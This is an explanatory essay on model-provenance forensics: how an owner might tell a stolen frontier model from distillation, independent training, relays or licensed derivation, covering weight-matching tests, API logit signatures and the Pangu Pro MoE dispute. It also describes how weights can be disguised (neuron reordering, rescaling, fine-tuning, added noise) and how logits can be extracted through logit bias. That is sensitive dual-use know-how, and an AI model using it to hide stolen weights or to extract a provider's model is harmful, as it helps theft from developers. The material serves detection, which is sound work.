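# Telling a stolen frontier model in use apart from independent development or distillation

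## What would a stolen model in use look like, and what else could look the same?

Model provenance is the study of whether an AI model's maker trained it from scratch, adapted somebody else's model, or copied one. For most models in circulation, this is a matter of credit and licensing, but it can also be a matter of theft for frontier models, the most capable ones, which a few companies build at great expense. A thief would want the model's weights, a file of numbers. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers without the owner's knowledge.

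An owner who suspects that a rival is running a stolen copy of its model can rarely inspect the rival's weights. Usually the owner can only observe the rival's service, which may answer in a familiar way, make familiar mistakes, or perform better than expected. A stolen copy would produce these signs, but so would several other causes, some of them lawful.

### How a model comes to exist

A large language model is a long sequence of arithmetic operations that use billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer first sets the weights at random, so the model's output is noise. The developer then trains the model by having it predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, comparing the prediction with the real token, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the prediction.

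*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail for a model with 32 billion weights. The developers first pretrained the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then trained it in two shorter stages, one on selected material such as mathematics and code and the other on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. Post-training took about nine more days and used worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The whole run would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, and Olmo 3 is small by frontier standards.

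The random start matters for provenance because two developers who follow the same recipe from different starting numbers end up with different weights, even if their models behave alike. Most of the work goes into pretraining, so someone who already has the weights can change a model's tone, name and habits in a few days while leaving the results of pretraining largely intact.

The developer of a finished model may keep the weights private and sell access through an API, an interface to which customers' programs send requests, or may publish the weights for anyone to download (an "open-weight" release). A few developers also publish checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model released with checkpoints from every major stage, the training code and the data mixtures. A thief who took only the final weights would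 have no earlier checkpoints to show.

### Five histories behind one resemblance

| Explanation | What the rival holds | Expected trace in the weights | Expected trace elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen copy | The owner's weights | Close match, often surviving further training | Behaviour close to the original; no requests to the owner's service |
| Distillation | The owner's outputs | No match | Similar answers; perhaps heavy use in the owner's logs |
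| Independent training | Neither | No match | Some similarity from common data |
| Relay | An account with the owner or a reseller | The rival has no weights of its own behind the service | The owner's own answers; irregular delays; requests in the owner's logs |
| Shared ancestor or licence | Weights, lawfully | Close match | Similar behaviour; a public release or a contract |

A thief can alter a stolen model to disguise it. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), a study of image-generating models, assumes an adversary who got the full weights from an insider or by reverse engineering and then tries to disguise them with methods such as further training, small random changes, pruning (cutting parts out) and quantisation (storing each number with less precision). The milder methods hide little from anyone who can compare the files. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a quantised copy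 of the open-weight model Mistral-7B with its original and measured a similarity of 0.998, where 1 means that the sampled weights point in the same direction. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The theft may leave traces in the owner's network, but running the copy leaves none there, because it runs on the thief's computers.

In distillation, a rival collects answers from the owner's model and trains a student model on them. The student's weights start either at random or from some other model, so Bin Adil and Aamir treat distillation as invisible to any comparison of weights. *Watermark Basins* (2026) notes that this matters when an owner looks for a hidden mark, because the owner trained the model that was stolen but never trained or altered a distilled student.

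Distillation is also an ordinary technique, which companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service, which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of doing in a joint advisory (September 2026). The advisory says the companies spread their requests over cloud providers, aggregators and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide who is sending them. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, it is even harder to detect distillers who buy conversations that third parties have already had with the model. A distiller who gets its data this way never appears in the owner's logs. Heavy harvesting in the logs is therefore some evidence of distillation, but its absence does little to rule distillation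 out.

Theft and distillation can also occur together. A thief could run the stolen weights in private, train a student model on their output, and publish only the student's text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) simulates this with two watermarked teachers, training a student of a different design on each teacher's continuations of 40,000 short passages. The watermark detector flagged about 80% of these students' texts, compared with under 1.5% of texts from students of unmarked teachers. This is good evidence that a student learned from the marked model, but the result would look the same if the student's maker had bought the text from a public service running that model.

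Independently trained models can be surprisingly similar, since developers draw on much the same public text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report an example from Pythia, a family of research models, in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Two Pythia models, trained separately on nearly the same text but with duplicate documents removed for one of them, agreed on 80% of output tokens. A model made by further training one of the two agreed with its parent on only 77%.

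A relay has no model of its own and forwards its users' requests to someone else's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar kind of commercial service: 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models through the reseller's own credentials and which turned up in 187 academic papers. Those sellers sometimes supply a cheaper model than the famous one they advertise. A rival that secretly relays instead presents a famous model as its own, but it forwards requests in a similar way and so shows similar symptoms. In about 35% of the paper's comparisons, response times varied more than twice as much as on the official service. The paper treats this only as a sign of inconsistency, since delays cannot identify the model behind a service. An owner that keeps the text of requests can run a better check by sending the rival a sentence that nobody would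 write by chance, then searching its own logs for it. A relay would pass the sentence back to the owner unless it rewords what it forwards, whereas a stolen copy never would.

Two models can also match for lawful reasons. If two companies build on the same downloadable model, their weights will be closely related even though neither took anything from the other. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* that a model may have several true ancestors, through chains of further training or through merging, so searching for a single parent can mislead. Documentation often doesn't settle the question. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier count in which more than 60% of models on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, had no recorded parentage. The lawful explanation mostly doesn't apply if the original developer trained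 its model from scratch and never released or licensed the weights. If it did license them, the dispute is about the terms of the contract.

### What an investigator can see

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, distinguish three levels of access to a suspect model. With black-box access, the investigator can only send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds token probabilities. For example, the service might report that "Paris" had a probability of 0.97 and "the" 0.01. White-box access means having the model's weights. An owner has white-box access to its own model but usually only black-box or grey-box access to the suspect model.

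The middle level of access, to token probabilities, has become less available. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns probabilities for only the 20 likeliest tokens, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never provided any. One developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none either. An investigator can partly recover the missing probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on an open model, the ranking of the estimated probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ranking with sixteen samples per prompt, and 0.71 with one. An investigator can usually get full access to a rival's weights only if the rival publishes them or hands them over, either voluntarily or because a court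 or government compels it.

Sometimes the investigator cannot query the suspect model and has only text it may have written, such as posts from a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues treat this as a separate and harder setting. But their tests, like all the others, need either a model that will answer or text that it wrote. A stolen copy used only inside an organisation, say to write its software or analyse its documents, gives outsiders neither, so they cannot test it. The owner must then depend on traces of the break-in, witnesses, or intelligence services. Even an organisation with a public service could offer customers a legitimate model and keep the stolen one for its own staff. Operators can also change the model behind an API, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a service that passes their checks in one period may not pass later.

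### What a statistical test can reject

Many provenance methods only check whether the similarity between two models exceeds a chosen threshold. Qiu and colleagues object that this puts no proven limit on how often the methods err. More rigorous tests report a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the suspect model had no connection to the owner's. Suppose the owner shuffled its training examples before training, as developers commonly do. An unconnected model's token probabilities would not be expected to follow the real order more closely than any other. The investigator scores how closely the suspect's probabilities follow the real order, then scores 99 random reshuffles in the same way. If the real order scores highest, the p-value is 1 in 100, or 0.01, because that would happen only 1% of the time with an unconnected model. The test of Kuditipudi and colleagues uses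 this reasoning. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1% chance that the suspect is unconnected, because that chance also depends on how plausible the accusation was to begin with.

A p-value is also unreliable if it rests on a poor comparison. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the two separately trained Pythia models with an older method, which judges a pair's similarity against that of unrelated reference models. It gave a p-value of about 0.00001, wrongly indicating that the two were related. The ten reference models came from other developers and were trained on other data, so they were a poor guide to how similar two models can become when trained on nearly the same text.

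A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Zhang and colleagues built a small testbed in which they knew what every service was running. Their fingerprint check wrongly flagged 3% of the trials on honest services and wrongly passed 5% of those on services that had substituted another model. A match is therefore 97% likely when the service runs the named model and 5% likely when it runs a substitute, a ratio of about 19. A mismatch favors a substitute by 95 to 3, a ratio of about 32. An investigator multiplies the starting odds by the ratio. If the odds that a service runs a particular model were 1 to 100, a match raises them to about 19 to 100, so the service is still more likely to be running something else.

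The figure of 19 holds only for those substitutes, which were ordinary models not built to pass for the ones they replaced. Zhang and colleagues concede that a sufficiently faithful imitation could in principle pass their checks. Suppose, for illustration, that a good student model passed the fingerprint check 60% of the time. A match would then favour the original model over the student by only 97 to 60, or about 1.6. That would barely help to tell theft from distillation, even though the same match can be strong evidence against independent training.

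This is why rejecting "independent" does not establish theft. What a rejection rules out depends on how the test defines the word. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares weights and counts two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even when one was distilled from the other. A rejection under that definition is evidence against ordinary distillation, but not against theft, licensed use or a shared ancestor. Kuditipudi and colleagues test for independence from the owner's whole training run. A student trained on the owner's outputs is not independent by that definition, because the run produced those outputs, and a relay certainly is not. Hu and colleagues sort suspects into "derived" and "independently trained", with no separate category for a distilled student.

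Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, propose a test for distillation. They train one set of stand-in models on the teacher's reasoning traces and another on reference answers alone, then use both sets to judge the suspect's score. In a preliminary trial with small models, the test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. However, its two hypotheses are "distilled" and "trained independently". A stolen copy is neither, so a low p-value would not rule out theft.

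## What do the weights show if they can be inspected?

An investigator who has both sets of weights can test whether the two models were trained from the same random initialisation. This test can usually distinguish a copied model from a distilled one, which is hard to do from behaviour, but it cannot show whether the copying was authorised.

### Why a student's weights differ from its teacher's

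Training moves each weight in small steps away from its starting value. When a student model is trained on a teacher's text, the text shows which words to produce but not which weights would produce them. A great many sets of weights would give nearly the same words, and training takes the student to one it can reach from its own starting values.

Experiments support this even for models that share more than a teacher and its student do. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared models built to the design of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family, and found that their fingerprints stayed specific to the random start even when the models saw the same data in the same order. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the 7-billion-weight OLMo design on the same dataset, changing only the random start and the order of the data. Comparisons at four points in training gave p-values scattered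 between 0.03 and 0.93, about what chance would produce. The run stopped at 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a frontier model's training.

The developers of FuseLLM-7B started from the weights of Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and also trained it to imitate the output probabilities of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) measured its distance from all three with a weight fingerprint that counts models as related if the distance is under 24. FuseLLM was 0.44 from Llama 2, but 56 and 45 from the two models it had only imitated. Zhang and colleagues concede that a negative result from their method therefore doesn't rule out distillation.

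The rule fails when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose a company further trains a public base model and sells access to the result, and a rival trains the same base on the company's answers. The two models' weights will match closely even though the rival took only outputs. An investigator should then compare both models with the base. A stolen copy should also share the company's changes to the base, while a student's changes should mostly be different. This comparison is finer but probably feasible. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that the geometry of weight matrices can distinguish models with a shared base by the amount of data and the method used in their later training.

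A student can also start from part of its teacher. DistilGPT2, a compressed version of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, began with some of GPT-2's layers, and Zhu and colleagues' test flags the two as related. A rival can do this only if it has the teacher's weights. If a frontier developer trained its model from scratch and never released it, an outsider would have no shared base to start from, so this exception matters little.

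Two developers could in principle get the same initial weights by accident, since a computer generates its "random" numbers from a seed, and programmers often choose the same seeds, such as 42. They would also need the same software and a network of exactly the same shape, which an accused company could try to show from its records.

### How a copy can look different

Even an exact copy can fail a simple comparison of weights. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes the answer on through its outgoing weights. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, and the rule replaces negative sums with zero. A thief copies the layer and swaps the two neurons. If both inputs are 1, the arithmetic is as follows.

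| Neuron | Incoming weights | Sum | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, position 1 | 2, −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Original, position 2 | 1, 4 | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Copy, position 1 | 1, 4 | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Copy, position 2 | 2, −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both layers output −2, and they would agree on every other input too, because the order in which the contributions are added makes no difference. But the incoming weights, read in order, are 2, −1, 1, 4 in the original and 1, 4, 2, −1 in the copy. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones, is −0.18, so a check that simply compares the weights in order would miss the theft.

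To undo the swap, the investigator computes the similarity of every original neuron to every neuron in the copy and chooses the matching with the highest total. The first original neuron has a similarity of −0.22 to the neuron in position 1 of the copy and 1 to the neuron in position 2, and the second has the reverse. Pairing each neuron with its counterpart gives a total of 2, while leaving them in place gives −0.43. If the thief has trained the copy further, the right pairs will score less than 1 but will still stand out unless the training has changed the weights drastically.

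Finding the best one-to-one pairing is called the linear assignment problem. A real layer may have more than 10,000 neurons, too many to try every ordering, but standard algorithms find the best one in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the layer's size. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) gives a time of roughly an hour for about 18,000 units on an ordinary processor.

Other disguises alter the attention layers, which compute how much each token draws on the others. These layers multiply "queries" by "keys", so a thief who doubles every query weight and halves every key weight changes all of those weights but none of the products. More elaborate versions multiply the queries by one matrix and the keys by another that cancels it. A thief can also reorder or rotate the coordinates the whole network uses to store information, as long as they adjust every layer to match.

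### Exact p-values from shuffled copies

Zhu and colleagues base a statistical test on the freedom to reorder neurons. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. They treat everything else about training, including the choice and order of data, as a fixed procedure.

The test relies on two facts about the owner's model. Its starting weights were random with no preferred order of neurons, so any reordering of the same values was equally likely. Standard training also treats a neuron the same way regardless of its position, so shuffling the neurons before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. The owner was therefore just as likely to have ended up with any shuffled version of the finished model. Statisticians call such versions exchangeable. The investigator can make as many as needed without retraining the model.

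The investigator then ranks the real model among, say, 99 shuffled versions by their similarity to the suspect, much as the previous section's test ranked the real training order among reshuffled ones. If the suspect had an independent start, each of the 100 versions is equally likely to be the most similar to it, so the p-value is again 0.01 if the real model ranks first.

The p-value is exact regardless of how the suspect model was trained. A dishonest rival can make the test miss a copy, but a low p-value remains reliable. The owner's training must satisfy the test's assumptions, which would fail if neurons were given different learning rates according to their position. Normal training does not do this.

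With 99 copies the p-value can never fall below 0.01, and using millions of copies would take too long. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a faster version that matches each neuron in one model to a neuron in the other and checks whether the matched neurons are in the same position. For independent models, the matching is a random ordering, and the probability that a random ordering comes close to the original one is known. This gives a p-value for each layer, and a standard formula combines them into one.

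They tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share Llama-7B's architecture. Public documentation showed that 69 pairs were related and 141 were not. The faster tests gave every related pair a p-value around or below 10^-308, roughly the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. One of the models, Llemma, was made from Llama 2 with a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Comparing the models' predictions worked much less well. Code Llama, which Meta made by further training Llama 2, differed from Llama 2 in its next-token probabilities more than two separately trained models differed from each other.

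Zhu and colleagues also examined Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. It was clearly related to Llama 2-70B, while two other models of the same shape gave p-values above 0.5. Meta had released Llama 2 for others to build on, so the match was evidence of ancestry but not of theft.

### Seeing through a disguise

A thief can defeat the exact test by shuffling the neurons after copying the model, because the test depends on each neuron keeping its place. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for this situation, based on the two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", that each neuron has in most modern language models. The network multiplies the results of the two sets together, so a thief who moves a neuron's gate weights must move its up weights to the same place, or the model will stop working.

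The investigator runs the same texts through both models and records every neuron's activations, the values it produces. The investigator then matches neurons between the models using only the gate activations, and again using only the up activations. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, the two matchings should agree, because both recover the same shuffle. For unrelated models, they should agree only by chance.

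This test does not guarantee an exact p-value. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that nobody can rearrange the gate and up weights separately without changing the output. In practice, the score behaved like a p-value. It was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 across the 141 unrelated pairs and was about 10^-308 or less for the related ones.

They then simulated a thief rebuilding parts of the model. They took Vicuna-7B, a derivative of Llama 2, and replaced one of its 32 feed-forward layers (which contain the neurons just described) with a randomly initialized layer twice as wide. They trained the new layer to reproduce the old one's output, and repeated the experiment for each of the other layers. The test still tied the retrained layer to Llama 2 every time. Students don't normally inherit their teacher's weights, but this layer learned from the exact numbers leaving a single layer, which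 apparently determine the individual neurons quite closely. An ordinary student sees only finished text. The experiment also changed only one layer at a time. If a thief distils the stolen copy into an entirely new network, a weight comparison will find nothing to match.

Weights can still reveal a model's origin after pruning. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, reducing each feed-forward layer from 14,336 neurons to 8,192. Zhu and colleagues tested every layer of one model against every layer of the other and identified which layers Meta had kept. The remaining neurons came from throughout the original layers. Zhang did the same for the smaller Llama 3.2-1B and concluded that its 16 layers were layers 0 to 5 of the 8B model, every third layer from 8 to 29, and the last two. Such detail is harder to explain away than a single similarity score because it shows how someone made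 the copy.

The activation test can also find shared parts in models that differ elsewhere or use a different kind of neuron. GPT-2 lacks the gate and up weights, so Zhu and colleagues first trained stand-in layers that have them. A known derivative of GPT-2 then scored about 10^-61, while unrelated pairs scored between 0.36 and 0.77.

### AWM and SELF

Other researchers have built fingerprints that are quicker to compute but give a similarity score and no p-value. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines linear assignment, which lines up corresponding parts of the two models, with a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA tabulates how similar every row of a matrix is to every other row. It then measures how well the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that rotating, rescaling or reordering the columns leaves the standard CKA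 score unchanged, because the rows keep the same relations to one another. Reordering the rows of only one model does change the score, so the parts have to be lined up first.

The standard version of CKA has a serious bias, which AWM avoids by using a corrected version. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) calculates that CKA reaches 0.976 for unrelated data with 200 rows of 8,192 numbers each. In so many dimensions, any two random rows are almost at right angles. Both tables then contain little besides each row's similarity to itself, so they agree. An earlier fingerprint called REEF applies CKA to the activations that two models produce for the same 200 texts. Zhang found that it scored two unrelated models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, above 0.8 in their first few layers.

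AWM separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones without an error, and each comparison took under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The related models had been heavily altered, including by long further training, reinforcement learning, pruning and the addition of image or sound input. But a method that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 40% chance of flagging none of the 90. Developers also make these alterations for ordinary reasons, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of how AWM would perform against a thief who knows the method and works against it.

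An investigator looking for copied weights would want models of different sizes in the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, to score low, because they normally start from separate random weights. Chen and colleagues criticise AWM for failing to distinguish models in the same series from unrelated ones, but this is hardly a fault in a theft investigation.

SELF, the fingerprint that Zhang and colleagues used on FuseLLM, multiplies each layer's query and key matrices together in two ways, so that the mixing disguise either cancels out or doesn't affect the features SELF measures. Those features are the singular values of one product (the amounts by which a matrix stretches space along its main perpendicular directions) and the eigenvalues of the other (the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it does not turn). These values don't change when a thief reorders the network's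 coordinates. The fingerprint is the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, and the distance between two models is the sum of the differences.

Known derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2-7B had distances of up to about 21, and unrelated models had distances of 34.5 or more. On a benchmark of 65 models, SELF classified 99.6% of cases correctly, compared with 89.4% for REEF. The 99.6% somewhat overstates SELF's accuracy, because the researchers chose the threshold of 24 after seeing that it gave the best result on the same benchmark. Some cases were also close to the threshold, such as a heavily pruned Llama 2 with no further training, which had a distance of 23.3. SELF missed a model whose maker had merged in only a small share of another model's weights.

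Zhang and colleagues tested their method against the disguises described above. Reordering the coordinates of a 1.3-billion-weight model changed its weights enormously but moved the fingerprint by only 0.005. Mixing the queries and keys moved it by at most 0.03. They then simulated a thief with full knowledge of the fingerprint by training Llama 2-7B to escape it. The distance stayed below 17 even after the training had ruined the model's ability to predict text. An attempt to imitate the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B also ruined the model, and the result remained far closer to Llama 2. These results are encouraging against the attacks tested, but the method uses only two matrices in each of eight layers, so a thief would know exactly which parts to rebuild.

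SELF also protects the accused, because it uses no test texts that could be chosen to produce a false match. REEF's similarity scores between Llama 2-7B and seven unrelated models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.68, depending on which texts the researchers used. The researchers also tested HuRef, another earlier fingerprint, by searching for an input that would make two unrelated models look alike. After 100 rounds, the similarity between Llama 2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B had risen from 28% to 95% without any change to either model. The accuser should therefore not choose the inputs when a method relies on them.

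### The Pangu Pro MoE dispute

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community used a comparison of model weights to publicly accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented the model as its own work. Outsiders could examine the claim because both companies had published their weights.

Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, which contains many parallel sub-networks and uses a few of them at a time. Developers can turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its layers into several experts and training further, a process called upcycling. The accusation was that Huawei had upcycled Qwen2.5-14B into Pangu Pro MoE without saying so.

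Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They calculated the standard deviation of each of the four attention matrices in every layer, which measures how widely a matrix's numbers spread. This gave each model four curves showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves and measured the correlation between the two models, which was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, they showed that the curves of a Qwen model still resembled those of the dense model from which Alibaba had openly upcycled it.

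Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Critics of the fingerprint objected that unrelated models can also correlate strongly on it.

The objection has force because the method reduces each matrix of millions of numbers to a single number, so each curve has only one point per layer, typically a few dozen in total. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar spreads, and two smooth curves can easily rise and fall together by chance. Even in the accusers' comparison, some correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attributed to shared methods and infrastructure. When Chen and colleagues tested the fingerprint in 2026, the results for models with independent origins overlapped substantially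 with those for models from the same series. A correlation of 0.927 was a good reason to investigate further but weak evidence of copying.

An anonymous writer who claimed to work on the Pangu team then published an account alleging that colleagues had built on other companies' models and concealed it. Outsiders could not confirm the writer's identity. The account made the accusation more plausible but supplied no evidence that others could check, though a real insider would know where to find training records.

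A much stronger test followed in August 2025. Zhang began with the models' embedding tables, which contain a list of numbers for each token. The two models have different token sets but share 101,486 tokens. Zhang looked for the rotation that brings one model's lists for these shared tokens closest to the other's.

Two unrelated models may well yield a rotation that fits to some extent, because the tokens mean the same things in both. But nothing would link a particular coordinate in one model to a particular coordinate in the other, so the rotation should blend them all together. If one model inherited its table from the other, the rotation should instead be close to a plain reordering, with each coordinate corresponding to just one other. Zhang measures this by finding the reordering that fits the rotation best and adding up how strongly each pair of coordinates corresponds. The total,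 c, can be no larger than the number of coordinates, n. For unrelated models, the p-value is roughly at most

n! × exp(−c²/2),

where n! is the number of possible reorderings and allows for having picked the best of them. With the 5,120 coordinates of Qwen2.5-14B, a total of about 280 would already pass Zhang's strict threshold of 2 × 10^-23. The total for Pangu and Qwen was 3,862, which gives a p-value below 10^-3,000,000. The attention layers and the feed-forward layers matched as well. Zhang concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B.

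The exact exponent is unreliable because the formula assumes an idealised randomness that real training only approximates, and Zhang warns that rounding errors could make the true p-value much larger. The controls are more persuasive. Zhang trained four small models from two random starts on two datasets. Models matched when they shared a random start and not otherwise, whether or not they were trained on the same data. The method also found no link between Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, or between the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

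Coincidence and distillation from a separate start are therefore no longer believable explanations for the match. The accusers appear to have been right that weights were reused, though their own fingerprint could not establish it. The comparison is symmetric, so it cannot show which model came first. Zhang relied on the release dates for that, since Qwen2.5-14B had come out about nine months earlier. Alibaba had published the model for anyone to download, so this was not a theft of secret weights. The remaining dispute was over whether Huawei had given proper credit and described its training truthfully.

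## What do the probabilities returned by a rival's service show?

The Pangu comparison depended on published weights. A rival that only sells access to its model keeps the weights private, but its service may return token probabilities. These depend on the weights in ways that the owner of a stolen model can test.

The simplest check is to send the same prompt to both models and compare the probabilities. An unchanged copy should match the original almost exactly. But a service may add hidden instructions to every prompt, which would change even an exact copy's probabilities. Researchers have therefore looked for features that stay the same whatever the prompt.

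### A signature in the last layer

A language model turns the text so far into a list of d numbers called a hidden vector, where d is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score, or logit.

In a toy model with a width of 2 and three tokens, suppose the output layer has the row (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (1, 1) for "the". The hidden vector (3, 2) gives scores of 3, 2 and 5. The score for "the" is always the sum of the other two, so a service that returned 3, 2 and 6 could not be using this layer. The possible scores all lie on a plane in three-dimensional space.

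If a model has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, each output is a list of 100,000 scores, but all the outputs lie in a subspace (a flat region, like a plane) of only 8,192 dimensions. Services return the logarithms of probabilities, which equal the scores minus a constant that is the same for every token. For an owner testing a suspect, the unknowns are the 8,192 entries of the hidden vector and the constant. The owner knows its own last layer, so it can solve for these 8,193 unknowns using the suspect's log probabilities for 8,193 tokens, and then predict the other 91,807. The predictions will be right to within rounding error if the suspect has the same last layer, and nearly all wrong if it doesn't. Hidden instructions don't affect the test, because they change only the hidden vector, which the owner solves for.

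Two groups applied this idea to commercial models in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used it to measure a model's width from outside. They sent thousands of random prompts and counted how many outputs were not linear combinations of the others, a number that stops rising when it reaches the width. For Meta's LLaMA 65B, the result was within two of the true width of 8,192. They found that OpenAI's ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. They also recovered the whole last layer of both OpenAI models for under $20, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

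A matching width is weak evidence of copying, since many models share a few widths. A thief can also disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768 by adding columns to its last layer and feeding them random noise. But the original subspace would still lie inside the larger one, so an owner who collected enough outputs could find it.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, proposed identifying a model by the subspace its outputs occupy. They compared an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70M with the subspaces of other checkpoints and similar models. The output fitted only the subspace of the checkpoint that had produced it. It did not fit even those of the checkpoints saved just before and after.

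However, a subspace is fairly easy to copy, because anyone who maps it through an API can adjust another model's outputs to fit. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore uses a second constraint. Almost all modern models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length shortly before the last layer. The rescaled vectors lie on a sphere, which the final weights stretch and rotate into a many-dimensional ellipse.

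Suppose the toy model rescales its vector to length 1 and then triples the first number. The score a for "Paris" and the score b for "Rome" must now satisfy

a²/9 + b² = 1.

Scores of 1.8, 0.8 and 2.6 pass. Scores of 2, 2 and 4 obey the sum rule but fail here, because 4/9 + 4 is not 1.

To check a real output, the owner reverses the stretching and measures the length of the result. The 2025 paper reports applying this check to outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss, after adjusting each model's outputs to fit the others' subspaces. Each output was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipse than to any other. The check also distinguished Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

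### What a match rules out

A distilled student should fail this check because its last layer was trained from its own random initialization. Neither of the two signature papers tested a student, but the check can tell apart even neighbouring checkpoints of one model, which are far more alike than a student and its teacher. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities would still only approximate them, so its outputs would lie near the teacher's ellipse but not on it.

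Copying the ellipse on purpose would be very expensive and slow. An ellipse in d dimensions has about d²/2 unknown coefficients, and a forger needs about that many outputs to find them. For a model of width 8,192, that is about 33.6 million outputs, which Finlayson and colleagues estimated would cost over $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The time needed to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the width. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion weights, but they warn that this is only a rough guide, and they have not proved that no faster method exists.

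This protects against outsiders but not against the accuser, who has the weights and can produce as many matching outputs as it likes. A neutral party should therefore collect the suspect's outputs.

If the probabilities match those from the owner's model, that is strong evidence against both independent training and distillation. As with matching weights, a match doesn't show whether the owner authorised the copy. A service that relays queries to the owner's model would also match.

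The absence of a match is much weaker evidence than a match. Any further training that changes the last layer also moves the ellipse, and Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that a dishonest provider could escape detection by slightly fine-tuning the model. Adding a little noise to the returned probabilities would also prevent a match. The signature stays the same if the operator changes the hidden instructions or trains only earlier layers. It usually survives quantisation too, because operators seldom quantise the last layer.

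Much of the subspace may survive a light alteration of the model. LoRA, a popular form of further training that takes little compute, limits the change in a weight matrix to a small number of directions, called the rank of the change. If a thief made a rank-16 change to the last layer, at least 8,176 of the subspace's 8,192 dimensions would stay the same. The 2024 paper suggests looking for this pattern but leaves a practical method to future work.

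### Which services still return probabilities

The signature check needs figures for thousands of tokens, but services have usually returned them only for the few most likely. Carlini and colleagues solved this with "logit bias", a setting that let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. Raising four tokens by a large known amount brings them into the top five alongside the model's normally most likely token. Subtracting that amount then gives their original scores relative to that token. An owner can test one output of a model with a width of 8,192 using scores for 10,000 tokens, which take 2,500 requests at four tokens each. At the GPT-3.5 Turbo prices that Finlayson and colleagues assumed in 2024, these requests would have cost about one cent.

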